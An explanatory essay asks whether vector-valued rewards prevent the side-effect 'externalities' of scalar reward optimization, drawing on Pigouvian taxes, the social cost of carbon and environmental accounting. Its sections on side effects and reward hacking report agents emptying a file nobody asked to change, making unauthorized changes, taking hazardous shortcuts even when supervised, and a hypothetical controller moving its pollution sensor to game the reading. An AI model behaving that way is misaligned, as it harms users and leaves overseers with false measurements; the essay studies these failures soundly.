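# Whether vector-valued objectives prevent the externality problems of scalar reward optimization

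## Side effects as externalities, and rewards with one or several components

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by giving it a numerical reward after each action. The agent learns to make the total reward as large as possible. Anything the reward leaves out doesn't affect what the agent learns, so an agent rewarded only for finishing a task may do damage along the way. Firms can cause harm for the same reason. A factory that pays for coal and labour but not for the fish its waste kills has no financial reason to keep the river clean, and economists call the harm to the people downstream an externality.

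One proposed remedy replaces the single number with a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for the task and others for harms such as pollution or breakage. Its supporters hope that an agent trained on such a list will do less damage. Whether it will is partly a question for economics, where people have long debated whether to price harms or record them separately. It is also a question of how to choose between options when each is better in one respect and worse in another.

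### What an externality is

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the person who chose it, and that the chooser does not take into account. Helbling's *Externalities*, a primer from the International Monetary Fund, gives pollution as the traditional example. A polluting factory weighs its production costs against its profit, but ignores the harm to home owners near the smokestack, the extra medical bills and the lost tourism. Its private cost is therefore lower than the social cost, the total borne by everyone, and it produces more than it would if it had to count that total. Externalities can also be benefits. A firm's research adds to knowledge that others use for free, so firms do too little of it.

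A harm can be an externality even when the person causing it knows about it. *What is an externality* (2015), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, argues this using the American case of Boomer v. Atlantic Cement, in which a cement factory's emissions fell on the people living nearby. The harm is an externality if it doesn't count in the decision that causes it. Economists agree less on whether the effect has to be unintended. *On the definition of externality as a missing market* (Berta, 2017) traces one influential definition to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who in 1969 treated an externality as an unpriced effect of one party's activity on another's welfare. That definition covers both deliberate and accidental harms, but some later economists tried to narrow the term to unintended by-products.

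### Why an agent's side effects resemble one

A side effect is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not require. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known example, in which a robot has to move a box across a room and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can add a penalty for breaking it, but the robot could do many other kinds of damage, such as shorting out a socket or damaging the walls. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so an agent pursuing it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. Amodei and colleagues also expect side effects to be bad on average, because the existing state of a room tends to reflect what people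 want from it.

They draw the comparison with economics when they discuss possible remedies. Avoiding side effects, they write, is a proxy for the real aim of avoiding negative externalities, and nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. This shifts attention from the size of a change to the people it affects. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) takes up the point and adds that one party's benefit may be another's harm. Its agent works in a simulated workshop where others will need the same tools. The agent's reward includes a term for how well the others can expect to do, multiplied by a "caring coefficient". At zero the agent ignores everyone else, and larger values make it more considerate. The reward is still a single number, so using a vector is not the only way to make a harm count.

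The analogy treats the agent as the firm and its reward as profit. Even damage to a vase belonging to the robot's own operator is then an externality, because the loss falls on someone other than the robot. An economist who saw the operator as the one making the choice would call that a badly designed tool, and would keep "externality" for damage to a neighbour's vase. *Aligned with Whom* draws the line where this economist would. Direct alignment concerns whether a system accomplishes its operator's goals, while social alignment also takes in the externalities it imposes on others. The distinction affects which harms get into a reward, because operators have more reason to list harms to themselves than harms to their neighbours.

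Researchers can now count the side effects of language-model agents that edit files and send email. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave frontier agents 150 coding tasks, each with one automatic test for the task and another for a particular harm. One task was to write a script that appended a second file to a first and could run again without appending the same text twice. An agent avoided the duplication by emptying the second file, which nobody had asked it to change. On average, the agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the designated harm. These figures don't estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary work, because Chen and colleagues reworded the tasks to bring out harm and kept only cases where an earlier agent had both succeeded and caused it.

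*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found a much lower rate. It ran 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, also with traps built in, and in 15.2% of runs the model made a change the user had not authorized. Among runs that met the user's goal, the figure was 12.8%, or 4.1% after excluding tasks with ambiguous wording, where the model should have asked before acting. Models with similar completion rates made unauthorized changes in anywhere from 5.5% to 25.9% of runs. An unauthorized change may be harmless, and the benchmark doesn't measure severity. Both sets of results are good evidence that an agent can finish a task and do damage in the same run. Neither compares training rewards, so they are no evidence that the scalar form of the reward is to blame.

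### Where the likeness fails

A firm can ignore smoke it knows it produces, but an agent may have no representation of the harm it causes. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) attributes many side effects to this missing knowledge. In its example, a self-driving car goes through puddles at full speed because its model includes travel time but not the undesirability of soaking pedestrians. Better sensors would not necessarily help, because a robot may observe the scratch it has just made on a wall and still have no information that people dislike scratches.

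A firm that can already measure what leaves its pipe may need only an incentive to reduce it, whereas the car needs somebody to identify splashing as a harm and supply a signal for it before any penalty can apply. Turning the reward into a vector does neither, because the vector contains only the harms that somebody put there. Impact measures, which are general scores of how much an agent has changed its surroundings, are an attempt to cover the rest. Language models are probably closer to the firm than to the car, because they have learned from a great deal of text about what people mind. The agent that emptied the file left a comment in its script saying that the line was there to avoid re-appending. The comment shows that it meant to empty the file, but not whether it represented the user's interest in keeping it.

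AI side effects can also be harder to identify than pollution. A steelmaker can often separate its smoke from its steel, but *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes AI harms that look like valid output. For example, a tutoring system that gives pupils the answers raises satisfaction scores while the pupils learn less. Giving that harm its own reward component requires a way to tell it apart from good teaching. Harm can also be difficult to trace to its source, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that nobody can make an actor bear a cost without knowing which actor caused it. Scale adds to the problem, because a clerk who misreads a page places one bad order, while an agent keeps placing bad orders until someone corrects the page or stops the agent.

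### From one reward to several

Take a controller that runs a factory beside a river. At each step it faces a *state*, which might include the orders in hand and the height of the water. It chooses an *action*, such as starting a production line, and a new state follows, perhaps with some randomness. It also receives a *scalar reward*, a single number that tells it how well it is doing. A *policy*, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions in each situation. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less, and since chance plays a part, what the agent tries to maximize is the expected return:

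V(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here r₁ is the reward after the first action, E is the average over chance, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. The agent learns by trying actions and shifting towards those that have raised the return, without instructions about how to behave.

A *vector reward* gives the agent a list of separate numbers, one for each objective. *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2022) keeps the rest of the set-up the same. Summing the vectors in the same way gives each policy a *value vector*, with one expected return per objective. For the factory, this would be one number for output and another for pollution, with pollution counted as negative so that higher is better for both.

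Any two policies can be compared when each has a single value, but not always when each has a value vector, because each policy may be better on a different objective. A policy can still be ranked above another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one, in which case it *Pareto-dominates* the other. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy dominates it, and the value vectors of all the Pareto-optimal policies form the *Pareto front*.

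Somebody has to supply more information to choose one option from the front. A common way to do this is with a *scalarization*, any function u that turns the vector into one number. The simplest is a weighted sum. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) explain in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that, in general, the function has to be applied to the accumulated return and not to the reward at each step. A weighted sum gives the same answer either way, but other functions may not.

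### A factory with three plans

Suppose the controller makes only one decision, the plan for the coming week, so that reward and return are equal. It chooses among three plans, whose output and river pollution are measured in arbitrary units.

| Weekly plan | Output (more is better) | River pollution (less is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full production | 10 | 10 |
| Cleaner process | 4 | 5 |
| Shutdown | 0 | 0 |

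A controller rewarded only for output compares 10, 4 and 0 and picks full production. It would do the same whether the pollution figure were 10 or 10,000, because pollution is an externality that its reward leaves out.

When the plans are compared on both output and pollution, none dominates another. Full production yields more output than the cleaner process but also more pollution, and both yield more output and more pollution than shutdown. All three are therefore Pareto-optimal. A fourth plan with output 4 and pollution 7 would not be, because the cleaner process matches its output and pollutes less. Pareto dominance rules out only this kind of waste, so a controller told to choose any Pareto-optimal plan could still choose full production, the dirtiest of the three.

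### Reward hacking

When the robot breaks the vase, its reward still correctly reflects that the box crossed the room. Reward hacking, by contrast, means raising the measured reward while the outcome the designers wanted gets worse. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it shuts its eyes. If the designers reward it for using cleaning supplies, because using them normally goes with cleaning, it may pour bleach down the drain.

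Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain reward hacking as a result of compression. The evaluator reduces the many features of an outcome that people care about to a score. Very different behaviours then earn the same score, including some that are bad but easy to produce, and training pushes the agent towards those. The distinction between reward hacking and side effects is not sharp. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) counts neglect of unmeasured qualities as reward hacking, alongside exploiting a learned reward and tampering with the environment, and warns against combining such different mechanisms into one rate.

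Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used small grid worlds to measure the gap between the reward an agent observes and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In one world, GPT-5-mini took a shortcut through a hazard whether or not a supervisor was present. It averaged 28.09 on the observed reward and 13.39 on the hidden score, where the maximum for each is about 40. Reinforcement learning on the observed reward widened the gap in smaller models. The prompts didn't state the goal, so some of this could be misunderstanding. When Çağatan and Zhao told one model the goal in a boat-race world, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, though another model reached 48.42 without being told.

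Amodei and colleagues list using several rewards as a possible defence, for instance by taking their average or minimum, because several might be harder to fool than one. They also note that some bad behaviours could affect all the rewards together. The factory example shows a simpler problem. Suppose the controller can run at full production and move the pollution sensor upstream. It then receives a vector with output 10 and pollution 0, which Pareto-dominates the three plans in the table that leave the sensor in place. Any rule that respects dominance will rank moving the sensor above those plans, so the separate entry for pollution protects the river only as far as the reading is accurate.

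### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The case for vector rewards contains two claims. The *listing claim* is that an agent does less harm when its objective accounts for that harm. The *vector claim* is that keeping the harm as a separate component helps more than including the same information in a single number.

Comparing an output-only controller with one that has a vector of output and pollution does not distinguish between the claims, because the controllers differ in both what they measure and the form of their reward. A scalar reward can also include harms. If the reward is output minus twice the pollution, the three plans score −10, −6 and 0, so the controller shuts the factory down. That may be a poor decision, but the reward accounts for pollution without a vector. A fair test would compare the vector controller with a scalar controller that also measures both output and pollution.

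A scalar reward can also include a term for the harm, so the case for vector rewards has to rest on something else. Hayes and colleagues offer several reasons. Engineers who fix a scalar in advance are guessing at trade-offs that the people affected should decide, and those people may change their minds. Some preferences can't be expressed as an additive reward, though how much this matters is part of a wider dispute over whether scalar reward is enough. Separate components also allow better explanations. If asked why it did not swerve to save a vase, a scalar agent can report that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451. An agent with separate components could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%, so its owner could see the trade-off and disagree with it.

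These advantages depend on someone using the separate entries, either to choose a policy or to check one. Hayes and colleagues note that a utility function, their term for the scalarization, ranks all policies and reduces the problem to one with a single objective. If the factory's owners know exactly how much output they would give up for a cleaner river, and apply that rule to the same readings, the controller will choose the same weekly plan whether it receives two numbers or one.

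## Putting a price on environmental harm

The factory's owners could use one number because they knew how much output a cleaner river was worth to them. Economists have spent about a century looking for such exchange rates for real harms, and anyone who adds a penalty for harm to an agent's reward faces much the same task.

### Pigou's tax

The standard remedy comes from the English economist Arthur Pigou. In *The Economics of Welfare*, he argued that self-interest leads people to put too many resources into activities that return more to the industrialist than to society as a whole. One of his examples was factory smoke, which damaged buildings and vegetables in large towns at no cost to the factory. He thought the state could bring private and social returns into line by subsidizing activities that benefit others and taxing those that harm them.

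Suppose a tannery discharges waste into a river above a fishery. The first tonne of waste each week lets it earn an extra $100, the second $80, and the next three $60, $40 and $20. Each tonne costs the fishery $50. Without a tax, the tannery discharges all five tonnes, earning $300 and costing the fishery $250. Under Pigou's scheme, an official estimates the *marginal damage*, the harm from one more tonne, at $50, and the government taxes the tannery that amount per tonne. The tannery now maximizes its profit after tax, so it stops at three tonnes, because the fourth would earn $40 and cost $50 in tax. Its profit before tax falls to $240, but the damage falls to $150, so the two businesses' combined gain before tax rises from $50 to $90, the most that any quantity of waste allows. The tax itself only moves money from the tannery to the government, and the fishery receives none of it unless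 the government passes it on.

In symbols, let B(e) be the tannery's profit before tax from discharging e tonnes, and D(e) the damage. Society does best where B(e) − D(e) is largest. For smooth curves this is where B′(e) = D′(e), so that one more tonne would add as much damage as profit. A tannery that pays a tax of t per tonne maximizes

B(e) − te

and stops where B′(e) = t. If the government sets t equal to the marginal damage at the efficient quantity, the tannery chooses that quantity without anyone ordering it to.

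A tax also divides a clean-up among several polluters at low cost. Suppose one mill can cut its first tonne of waste for $20 and its second for $30, while a second mill must spend $80 a tonne. Ordering each mill to cut one tonne costs them $100 in total. With a tax of $50 a tonne, the first mill cuts both tonnes for $50 in total, and the second pays the tax instead. The government doesn't need to know which mill can cut waste more cheaply, which helps because the owners have reason to exaggerate their costs.

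### When the tax works

The tax has to equal the marginal damage at the efficient quantity of waste, which may differ from the marginal damage today. If each extra tonne does more harm than the last, a flat tax based on the damage at today's higher level of pollution will be too high. Someone also has to measure the waste accurately, and the tax has to vary between towns if a tonne does more harm in one than in another.

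A pollution tax also depends on polluters responding as competitive, profit-maximizing firms would. Medema (2020), a historian of economics, notes that Pigou's argument concerns "simple competition". A monopolist already produces less than the efficient amount to keep its price up. A pollution tax may lead it to cut output further, and the harm to its customers may exceed the benefit of cleaner air.

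In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) objected to treating the factory as the only party whose behaviour matters. Stopping the smoke harms the factory, just as the smoke harms its neighbours, and the neighbours may avoid the damage more cheaply. If the two sides could bargain at no cost, they would reach an efficient arrangement without a tax. This argument is good for a tannery and a fishery, but much weaker for air pollution over a city, where several million people would have to bargain.

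### Finding a price where there is no market

The tannery example assumed the $50 figure. A fishery's losses are fairly easy to price because people buy fish, but nobody trades clear views or the survival of a species of frog. Some people deny that such things can have a price. Economists who disagree have several ways to estimate one.

*Stated-preference* methods use surveys. A questionnaire might describe a plan to save a wetland and ask whether the respondent would vote for it if it added $40 to the household's taxes. Researchers vary the amount between respondents and use the answers to estimate what people are willing to pay. Surveys can capture the value people place on somewhere they will never visit, which market data don't show. But respondents don't actually have to pay, so they tend to overstate what they would pay. They often offer about the same amount to save a few thousand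 birds as to save a hundred times as many. They also ask for more to accept a loss than they would pay to prevent it, so the result depends on whether the survey treats clean air as something they already own.

*Revealed-preference* methods infer prices from what people do. Houses under a flight path sell for less than similar houses elsewhere, and the difference gives a price for noise. Wages can give a price for risk. If workers accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, then 10,000 of them together receive an extra $10 million for one expected death. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. The inference fails if the workers don't know the risk or have no other job to go to.

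The price also depends on income. In *Seven Recommendations for Pricing Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2023) report that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) scales the value of a statistical life in proportion to a country's income, so a death in a poor country counts for less than one in the United States. They defend the practice by arguing that people with less money have other priorities for spending it. *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone*, a post from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, endorses the opposite view, that adding up what people will pay systematically undervalues those with fewer resources. The dispute matters a great deal because avoided deaths are the largest category of benefit in the climate models that estimate them separately.

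A third approach uses the cost of avoiding or repairing the damage, such as the price of a filter or of replanting a forest. Engineers can often supply these figures quickly, but the figures measure the cost of the remedy, not the harm. A $200 valve may prevent a leak that would kill a hundred people, and no amount of spending brings back an extinct species. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) warns that the cost of meeting an emissions target is not an alternative way to value damage. In 2009, Britain stopped basing its carbon values on damage estimates and began deriving them from its climate targets. Such a value is a *shadow price*, the price implied by a constraint. It shows how hard the target is to meet but not whether the target is right.

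### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the most closely studied price for a harm without a market. It is the monetary value of the net harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide in a given year. Economists start from projections of population, income and emissions, and use a climate model to calculate how much warming an extra tonne would cause. They then use damage functions to estimate the monetary losses from that warming. Finally, they convert future losses into a value today, which is called *discounting*.

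US agencies began using such estimates regularly after a federal court sent back a fuel-economy rule in 2008. The transport department had given no value to cutting emissions because estimates varied widely. The court wrote that "the value of carbon emissions reduction is certainly not zero". An interagency working group produced common figures from 2009 onwards, and later administrations changed them repeatedly. The table gives the central values, in 2020 dollars, for a tonne emitted in 2020.

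| Official estimate | Value per tonne | Discount rate | Damages counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama administration | $51 | 3% | Worldwide |
| First Trump administration | $7 | 3% | United States only |
| Biden administration, interim | $51 | 3% | Worldwide |
| EPA, 2023 | $190 | 2% | Worldwide |
| Second Trump administration, from 2025 | None | – | – |

The fall from $51 to $7 came from a change in whose losses counted. Fraas and colleagues point out that the economic model and the discount rate were the same for both figures. GAO's *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a review by Congress's audit office, adds that the first Trump administration also began reporting values at a 7% discount rate and stopped reporting them at 2.5%. At 7%, the figure was about $1 a tonne in one 2019 rule.

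Discount rates matter so much because carbon dioxide does damage for centuries. At a rate of r, damage D that occurs t years from now counts today as

D / (1 + r)ᵗ

A loss of $1,000 a century from now therefore counts as $138 at 2%, $52 at 3% and about $1 at 7%. EPA's 2023 estimates for a tonne emitted in 2020 were $120 at a starting rate of 2.5%, $190 at 2% and $340 at 1.5%, so a difference of one percentage point nearly tripled the price. The choice of damage model mattered less, with the highest of the agency's three models giving a value only 9% to 19% above the lowest. According to E&E News' *4 things to know about EPA's new climate damage metric*, the rise from $51 to $190 came partly from the lower discount rate and partly from newer research.

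Better climate science can't settle the two choices that moved the price most, which are whose losses to count and how much to discount future ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) sets out the dispute over whose losses to count. Supporters of a worldwide figure argue that damage abroad also affects Americans, and that other countries may cut their emissions if the United States does. Opponents doubt that others will reciprocate and think federal rules should serve the domestic public. Fraas and colleagues would publish both a worldwide and a domestic figure. They also consider EPA's discount rates too low, because the agency based them on the returns on government bonds, which few households own. Buyers of used cars behave as if they discounted the future at 13% a year on average, and one study of household appliances found 20%. These rates reflect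 how people trade off their own money over a few years, so they are poor evidence of what people owe to those who will be alive in 2200.

To put a price on carbon, EPA's economists still had to list the harms one by one, and even the $190 figure is incomplete. EPA acknowledges that its models omit most damage from extreme weather and changes in rainfall, as well as ocean acidification and the crossing of climate tipping points, and that omitting these harms amounts to pricing them at zero. It therefore expects the figure to be too low.

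### Leaving the price blank

In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. That May Clark (2025), the acting head of the White House's regulatory office, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* that the government no longer had a uniform estimate. Even where agencies had to count emissions, he told them not to put a dollar value on the effects, because he considered the uncertainties too great. Some of the uncertainties he listed are real, including future economic growth and the right discount rate. But he also listed whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, and the evidence that they are is strong. A news report by Lisa Friedman quoted Michael Greenstone, an economist who helped bring the metric into US policy, as saying the guidance meant that "feelings, not facts" would guide decisions.

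EPA's repeal of greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February 2026 illustrates the effect of leaving environmental harm unpriced. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) reports that EPA expects the repeal to add the equivalent of 8.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2055. EPA put no price on the climate damage or on the health effects of other exhaust pollutants. Its four scenarios ranged from a net loss of $180 billion to a net gain of $920 billion. In 2024 it had calculated that introducing the latest of these standards would bring net benefits of more than $2 trillion. The missing price did not decide the matter alone, since the two analyses also make different assumptions about fuel costs and tax credits, and EPA's legal case for the repeal was that it lacked the authority to set the standards.

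Because EPA still reported the tonnes of emissions, readers can apply a carbon price themselves. Dividing $920 billion by 8,300 million tonnes gives about $111 a tonne, and at any higher price even the most favourable scenario becomes a net loss. The Biden administration's interim value of $51 is below that threshold, and EPA's later value of $190 is above it. This rough calculation ignores discounting and the rise in official values over time. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, a fuller analysis published by Resources for the Future in August 2026, covers only light-duty vehicles and estimates that the repeal will cost society at least $700 billion by 2050. It includes the cost of climate damage, which EPA left out, but it also counts fuel savings over a vehicle's whole life, whereas EPA counted two and a half years of them, so only part of the difference between the two results comes from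 the carbon price.

The Columbia post's author helped produce the Biden administration's estimates and now thinks the government is better off without them. The post argues that a modeller can get almost any number by swapping one reasonable assumption for another. But it rejects this as a reason to drop climate rules, since governments work against nuclear proliferation without a precise estimate of what a nuclear war would cost. The European Union justifies strict climate rules without pricing the damage they prevent.

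Both the post and the White House guidance would drop the price, but the post would also stop judging climate policy by a dollar total. EPA kept the total, and leaving the price blank in a sum of costs and benefits has the same effect as setting it to zero, the one value the court had ruled out in 2008.

### Green GDP

Some governments have tried to correct the accounts of a whole economy in the same way. A country that fells its forests and sells the timber records the sales in its gross domestic product (GDP) and subtracts nothing for the lost trees. Green GDP is meant to put this right:

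Green GDP = GDP − environmental costs − social costs

Environmental costs usually cover the depletion of resources such as oil and timber, and damage to soil, water and wildlife. Social costs include the extra health care that pollution makes necessary. Subtracting these costs requires putting a price on each item, so the calculation has all the difficulties of valuation.

In 2004 China's premier, Wen Jiabao, announced that green GDP would replace ordinary GDP in judging the performance of officials. The first report, published in 2006, put the losses from pollution in 2004 at 511.8 billion yuan, or 3.05% of the economy. That figure left out the depletion of natural resources. Even so, the adjustment brought growth in some provinces down to nearly zero. The government withdrew its support in 2007 and suppressed the report for 2005. Collecting the data had been slow and expensive, but the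 larger obstacle was probably political. Many local officials had connections with polluting businesses, and the new number would have made their records look worse.

Something similar had already happened in the United States. In 1994 the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, published early results suggesting that GDP overstated what mining added to the country's wealth. Mining companies objected, and the following year a congressman from West Virginia's coal country sponsored an amendment that stopped the work.

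### The factory at two prices

A penalty weight in an agent's reward acts as a price. If the factory controller's reward is output minus p times pollution, then one unit of pollution cancels p units of output. The "caring coefficient" in Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' workshop is the same kind of weight.

| Weekly plan | Reward at price p | p = 0.9 | p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full production | 10 − 10p | 1 | −1 |
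| Cleaner process | 4 − 5p | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Shutdown | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a price of 0.9 the controller runs the factory at full production, and at 1.1 it shuts the factory down. The switch comes at exactly 1, so a designer who knows only that the price should be between 0.9 and 1.1 can't predict whether the river will get ten units of pollution or none. No price makes the cleaner process rank first, which is a more general limitation of weighted sums. The tannery was less sensitive to the price because it could adjust its discharge one tonne at a time, and any tax between $40 and $60 would have led it to discharge three tonnes. The effect of an error in the price therefore depends on the agent's options, which the designer may not know.

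A change in behaviour this large can lead to only a small loss. If the right price is 1.1 and the designer uses 0.9, the controller chooses full production, which at the right price is worth 1 unit less than shutting down. The loss is small because the plans are almost equally good near the switching point. But if the right price is 5, a controller using 0.9 still chooses full production, and the loss is 40 units. Even after decades of research on a single pollutant, the official US carbon price rose 27-fold between the first Trump administration and EPA's 2023 report. A designer who weighs broken vases or deleted files against finished tasks has much less evidence to work from, and should expect to be wrong by more than 10%.

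These are difficulties in knowing what a harm is worth, and keeping pollution as a separate entry doesn't resolve them. It does let people change the price later, as with the tonnes in the EPA's repeal, if someone kept the record.

Pricing also has advantages for a designer. Other people can read and dispute a weight of 1.1, as Americans have disputed the social cost of carbon, whereas a reward that omits pollution implicitly gives it a weight of zero. Setting an explicit weight forces the designer to decide how much output a cleaner river is worth before the controller starts making that choice every week. A company that runs twenty factories can also give every controller the same weight, so that the factories cut pollution where doing so reduces output least. If twenty engineers each picked their own weight, one factory might give up five units of output to prevent a unit of pollution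 that another could have prevented by giving up one.

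## Recording environmental harms in separate accounts

Readers could put their own carbon price on the EPA's vehicle repeal because the agency had reported the tonnes separately from the dollars. Statisticians have built an international system for such records, the System of Environmental-Economic Accounting (SEEA). A country that uses it records a vector of physical quantities, such as timber in cubic metres and carbon dioxide in tonnes, alongside economic accounts in money.

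### What the accounts contain

A *physical account* is a record of an environmental stock or flow in its own unit. An account of a stock works like a bank statement. For an invented country's timber, it might look like this:

| Standing timber | Million cubic metres |
|---|---|
| Stock on 1 January | 500 |
| Growth | +20 |
| Felling | −26 |
| Fire and storm losses | −4 |
| Stock on 31 December | 490 |

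Flow accounts show who supplied and who used something during the year, or which industries released it. The European Union's version has nine parts, according to a document from the Council of the EU, and the part on air emissions covers six greenhouse gases and seven other pollutants.

These tables connect to the economic accounts because both use the same industry categories. The United Nations' *SEEA Central Framework* calls the result a combined presentation of physical and monetary data. One row might show that papermaking added $2 billion to the economy, employed 10,000 people and used 300 million cubic metres of water. A reader can use that row to calculate how much water papermaking used for each dollar it added, without anyone having to decide what the water is worth.

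The UN Statistical Commission, where governments agree on statistical rules, adopted this framework as the international standard in 2012 (United Nations, *System of environmental-economic accounting 2012*, 2014). In 2021 it adopted a second part for ecosystems, which covers the size and condition of a forest or wetland and what it does for people, such as filtering the air.

According to Chow's presentation *Adoption of SEEA Ecosystem Accounting as an International Statistical Standard*, the commission adopted chapters 1 to 7 of the 2021 manual, on the framework and the physical accounts, as a standard. Chapters 8 to 11, on money values, only describe "internationally recognized statistical principles and recommendations" for countries that want to value their ecosystems, and the commission asked its experts to resolve the remaining methodological problems. It also asked them to make the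 difference in status clear in the chapters themselves, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Technical Committee on the SEEA Ecosystem Accounting (Area B2) Summary note* (2021).

The accounts that countries compile follow the same pattern. UNCEEA's *Results of the 2025 Global Assessment of Environmental-Economic Accounting and Supporting Statistics* (2026), a survey of national statistical offices, found that 98 countries had compiled at least one account in the previous five years. Of these, 47 recorded the extent of their ecosystems and 34 recorded ecosystem services in physical units. Only 18 put a money value on the services, and 10 on the ecosystems themselves. Coverage also varies among the physical accounts, as 68 countries had an energy account and only 16 had one for waste.

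### Depletion in the economic accounts

The UN Secretary-General welcomed the ecosystem accounts by saying that the world would no longer treat "mindless environmental destruction" as economic progress. But the manual for these accounts did not change GDP, which follows a separate standard, the System of National Accounts. The 2008 edition of that standard left the depletion of natural resources out of every measure of income. Singh (2025) explains that it recorded depletion under "other changes in the volume of assets", a category that also includes losses from earthquakes.

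The Statistical Commission adopted a new edition in March 2025, as a guidance note from the United Nations (2025) records. It treats depletion as a cost of production, like wear on machinery, and deducts it from net domestic product (NDP):

NDP = GDP − depreciation − depletion

Suppose a country has a GDP of 100, wears out machinery worth 15 and uses up oil reserves worth 8. Its NDP is 85 under the old rules and 77 under the new ones, while its GDP is 100 under both. The OECD's *Measuring Natural Resources in the National Accounts* expects statistical offices to publish NDP growth as well as GDP growth. Changemakr Asia reported that governments agreed to call NDP the "conceptually preferred measure of economic growth" and to try to make the changes by 2029 or 2030.

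Moving an item from a separate record into the sum brings back the problems of pricing it. For its experimental estimates, the IMF's *Recent updates to the SNA and BPM* (2026) approximates depletion by the extractive industry's entire net operating surplus, which is quick but rough.

The new deduction also has little to do with externalities. A country that pumps its oil has less left to sell, and that loss falls on the oil's owner. NDP deducts nothing for the harm that burning the oil does to other people. Accountants call damage to the condition of ecosystems *degradation*, and they haven't settled how to record it. In March 2026, a further United Nations (2026) note on aligning the SEEA with the new rulebook proposed leaving degradation to a separate paper and postponing recommendations on the monetary value of depleted water.

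### Dashboards and composite indices

In 2008 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, asked the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on what governments should measure besides GDP. Their 2009 report leaned towards a dashboard of separate indicators over a composite index, which averages indicators into one score. They compared the index to a car with a single dial that combined the speed with the remaining petrol, so that the driver, who needs both numbers, could not work out either.

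Combining output and pollution into one index can hide environmental harm. Suppose the factory's owners score each plan by adding output to cleanliness, defined as 10 minus pollution. Full production scores 10 + 0 = 10, the cleaner process 4 + 5 = 9, and shutdown 0 + 10 = 10. The totals alone don't distinguish the plan that harms the river most from the one that doesn't harm it. The equal weights are also arbitrary, and a slightly larger weight on cleanliness would give shutdown the highest score.

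Insee, the French statistical office, describes the commission's report as guidelines for constructing a dashboard. The commission did not propose a ready-made one. The chairs of a follow-up group at the OECD later repeated that no single metric is good enough, even for judging the economy alone, and that policy needs a dashboard.

However, a dashboard doesn't settle tradeoffs between its indicators. If employment rises and the rivers get dirtier, a minister still has to approve or reject the next factory, and either answer implies something about how much clean water a job is worth. The 2009 report acknowledged that most dashboards don't rank their indicators and that they lack the single headline figure that made GDP so successful. A statistical office has good reason not to choose the weights for its readers, who want different things from the statistics, but a controller that has to pick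 a plan every Monday must settle the tradeoffs.

### Whether a gain in one account can offset a loss in another

Economists have a version of this dispute about what one generation owes the next. They treat forests, oil, machines and skills as forms of capital, meaning stocks that people will draw on in future. Under *weak sustainability*, a country may run down one stock as long as it builds up others of at least equal value. If ΔKᵢ is the change in stock i over the year and pᵢ is its shadow price, the country has to satisfy

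p₁ΔK₁ + p₂ΔK₂ + … ≥ 0

On this view Norway does nothing wrong by turning its oil into shares and bonds, provided that it saves enough of the proceeds. Under *strong sustainability*, some natural stocks have no adequate substitute, and the country has to keep each of those above a minimum of its own:

Kᵢ ≥ Kᵢ(min) for every critical stock i

A larger pension fund would not make up for the loss of the ozone layer. The weak test combines the entries of the vector in a weighted sum, while the strong test keeps them separate and sets minimum values for some of them.

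Neither test suits every stock. Weak sustainability is reasonable for copper, because people want copper mainly for what it does and can often use aluminium or glass fibre instead. It is much less convincing for a stable climate. It also depends on somebody investing in a replacement for what is used up. The Pacific island of Nauru mined most of its phosphate and put some of the money into a trust fund, which then lost most of its value. If strong sustainability protected every natural stock, nobody could mine anything, so its supporters usually confine it to "critical" stocks. They then have to decide which stocks are critical and how low each may go.

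### Whether separate accounts have reduced harm

A separate account might reduce harm even without a rule for using it, if it embarrasses the people responsible or shows them waste they had overlooked. One of the better tests comes from Britain, which in 2013 required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions. In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) found that these companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to other European firms over the same period, with no significant change in their gross margins. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because an earlier version of the study (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2020) put the cut at 14% to 18%. That version also found that production costs rose by 9%, though higher sales almost made up for this.

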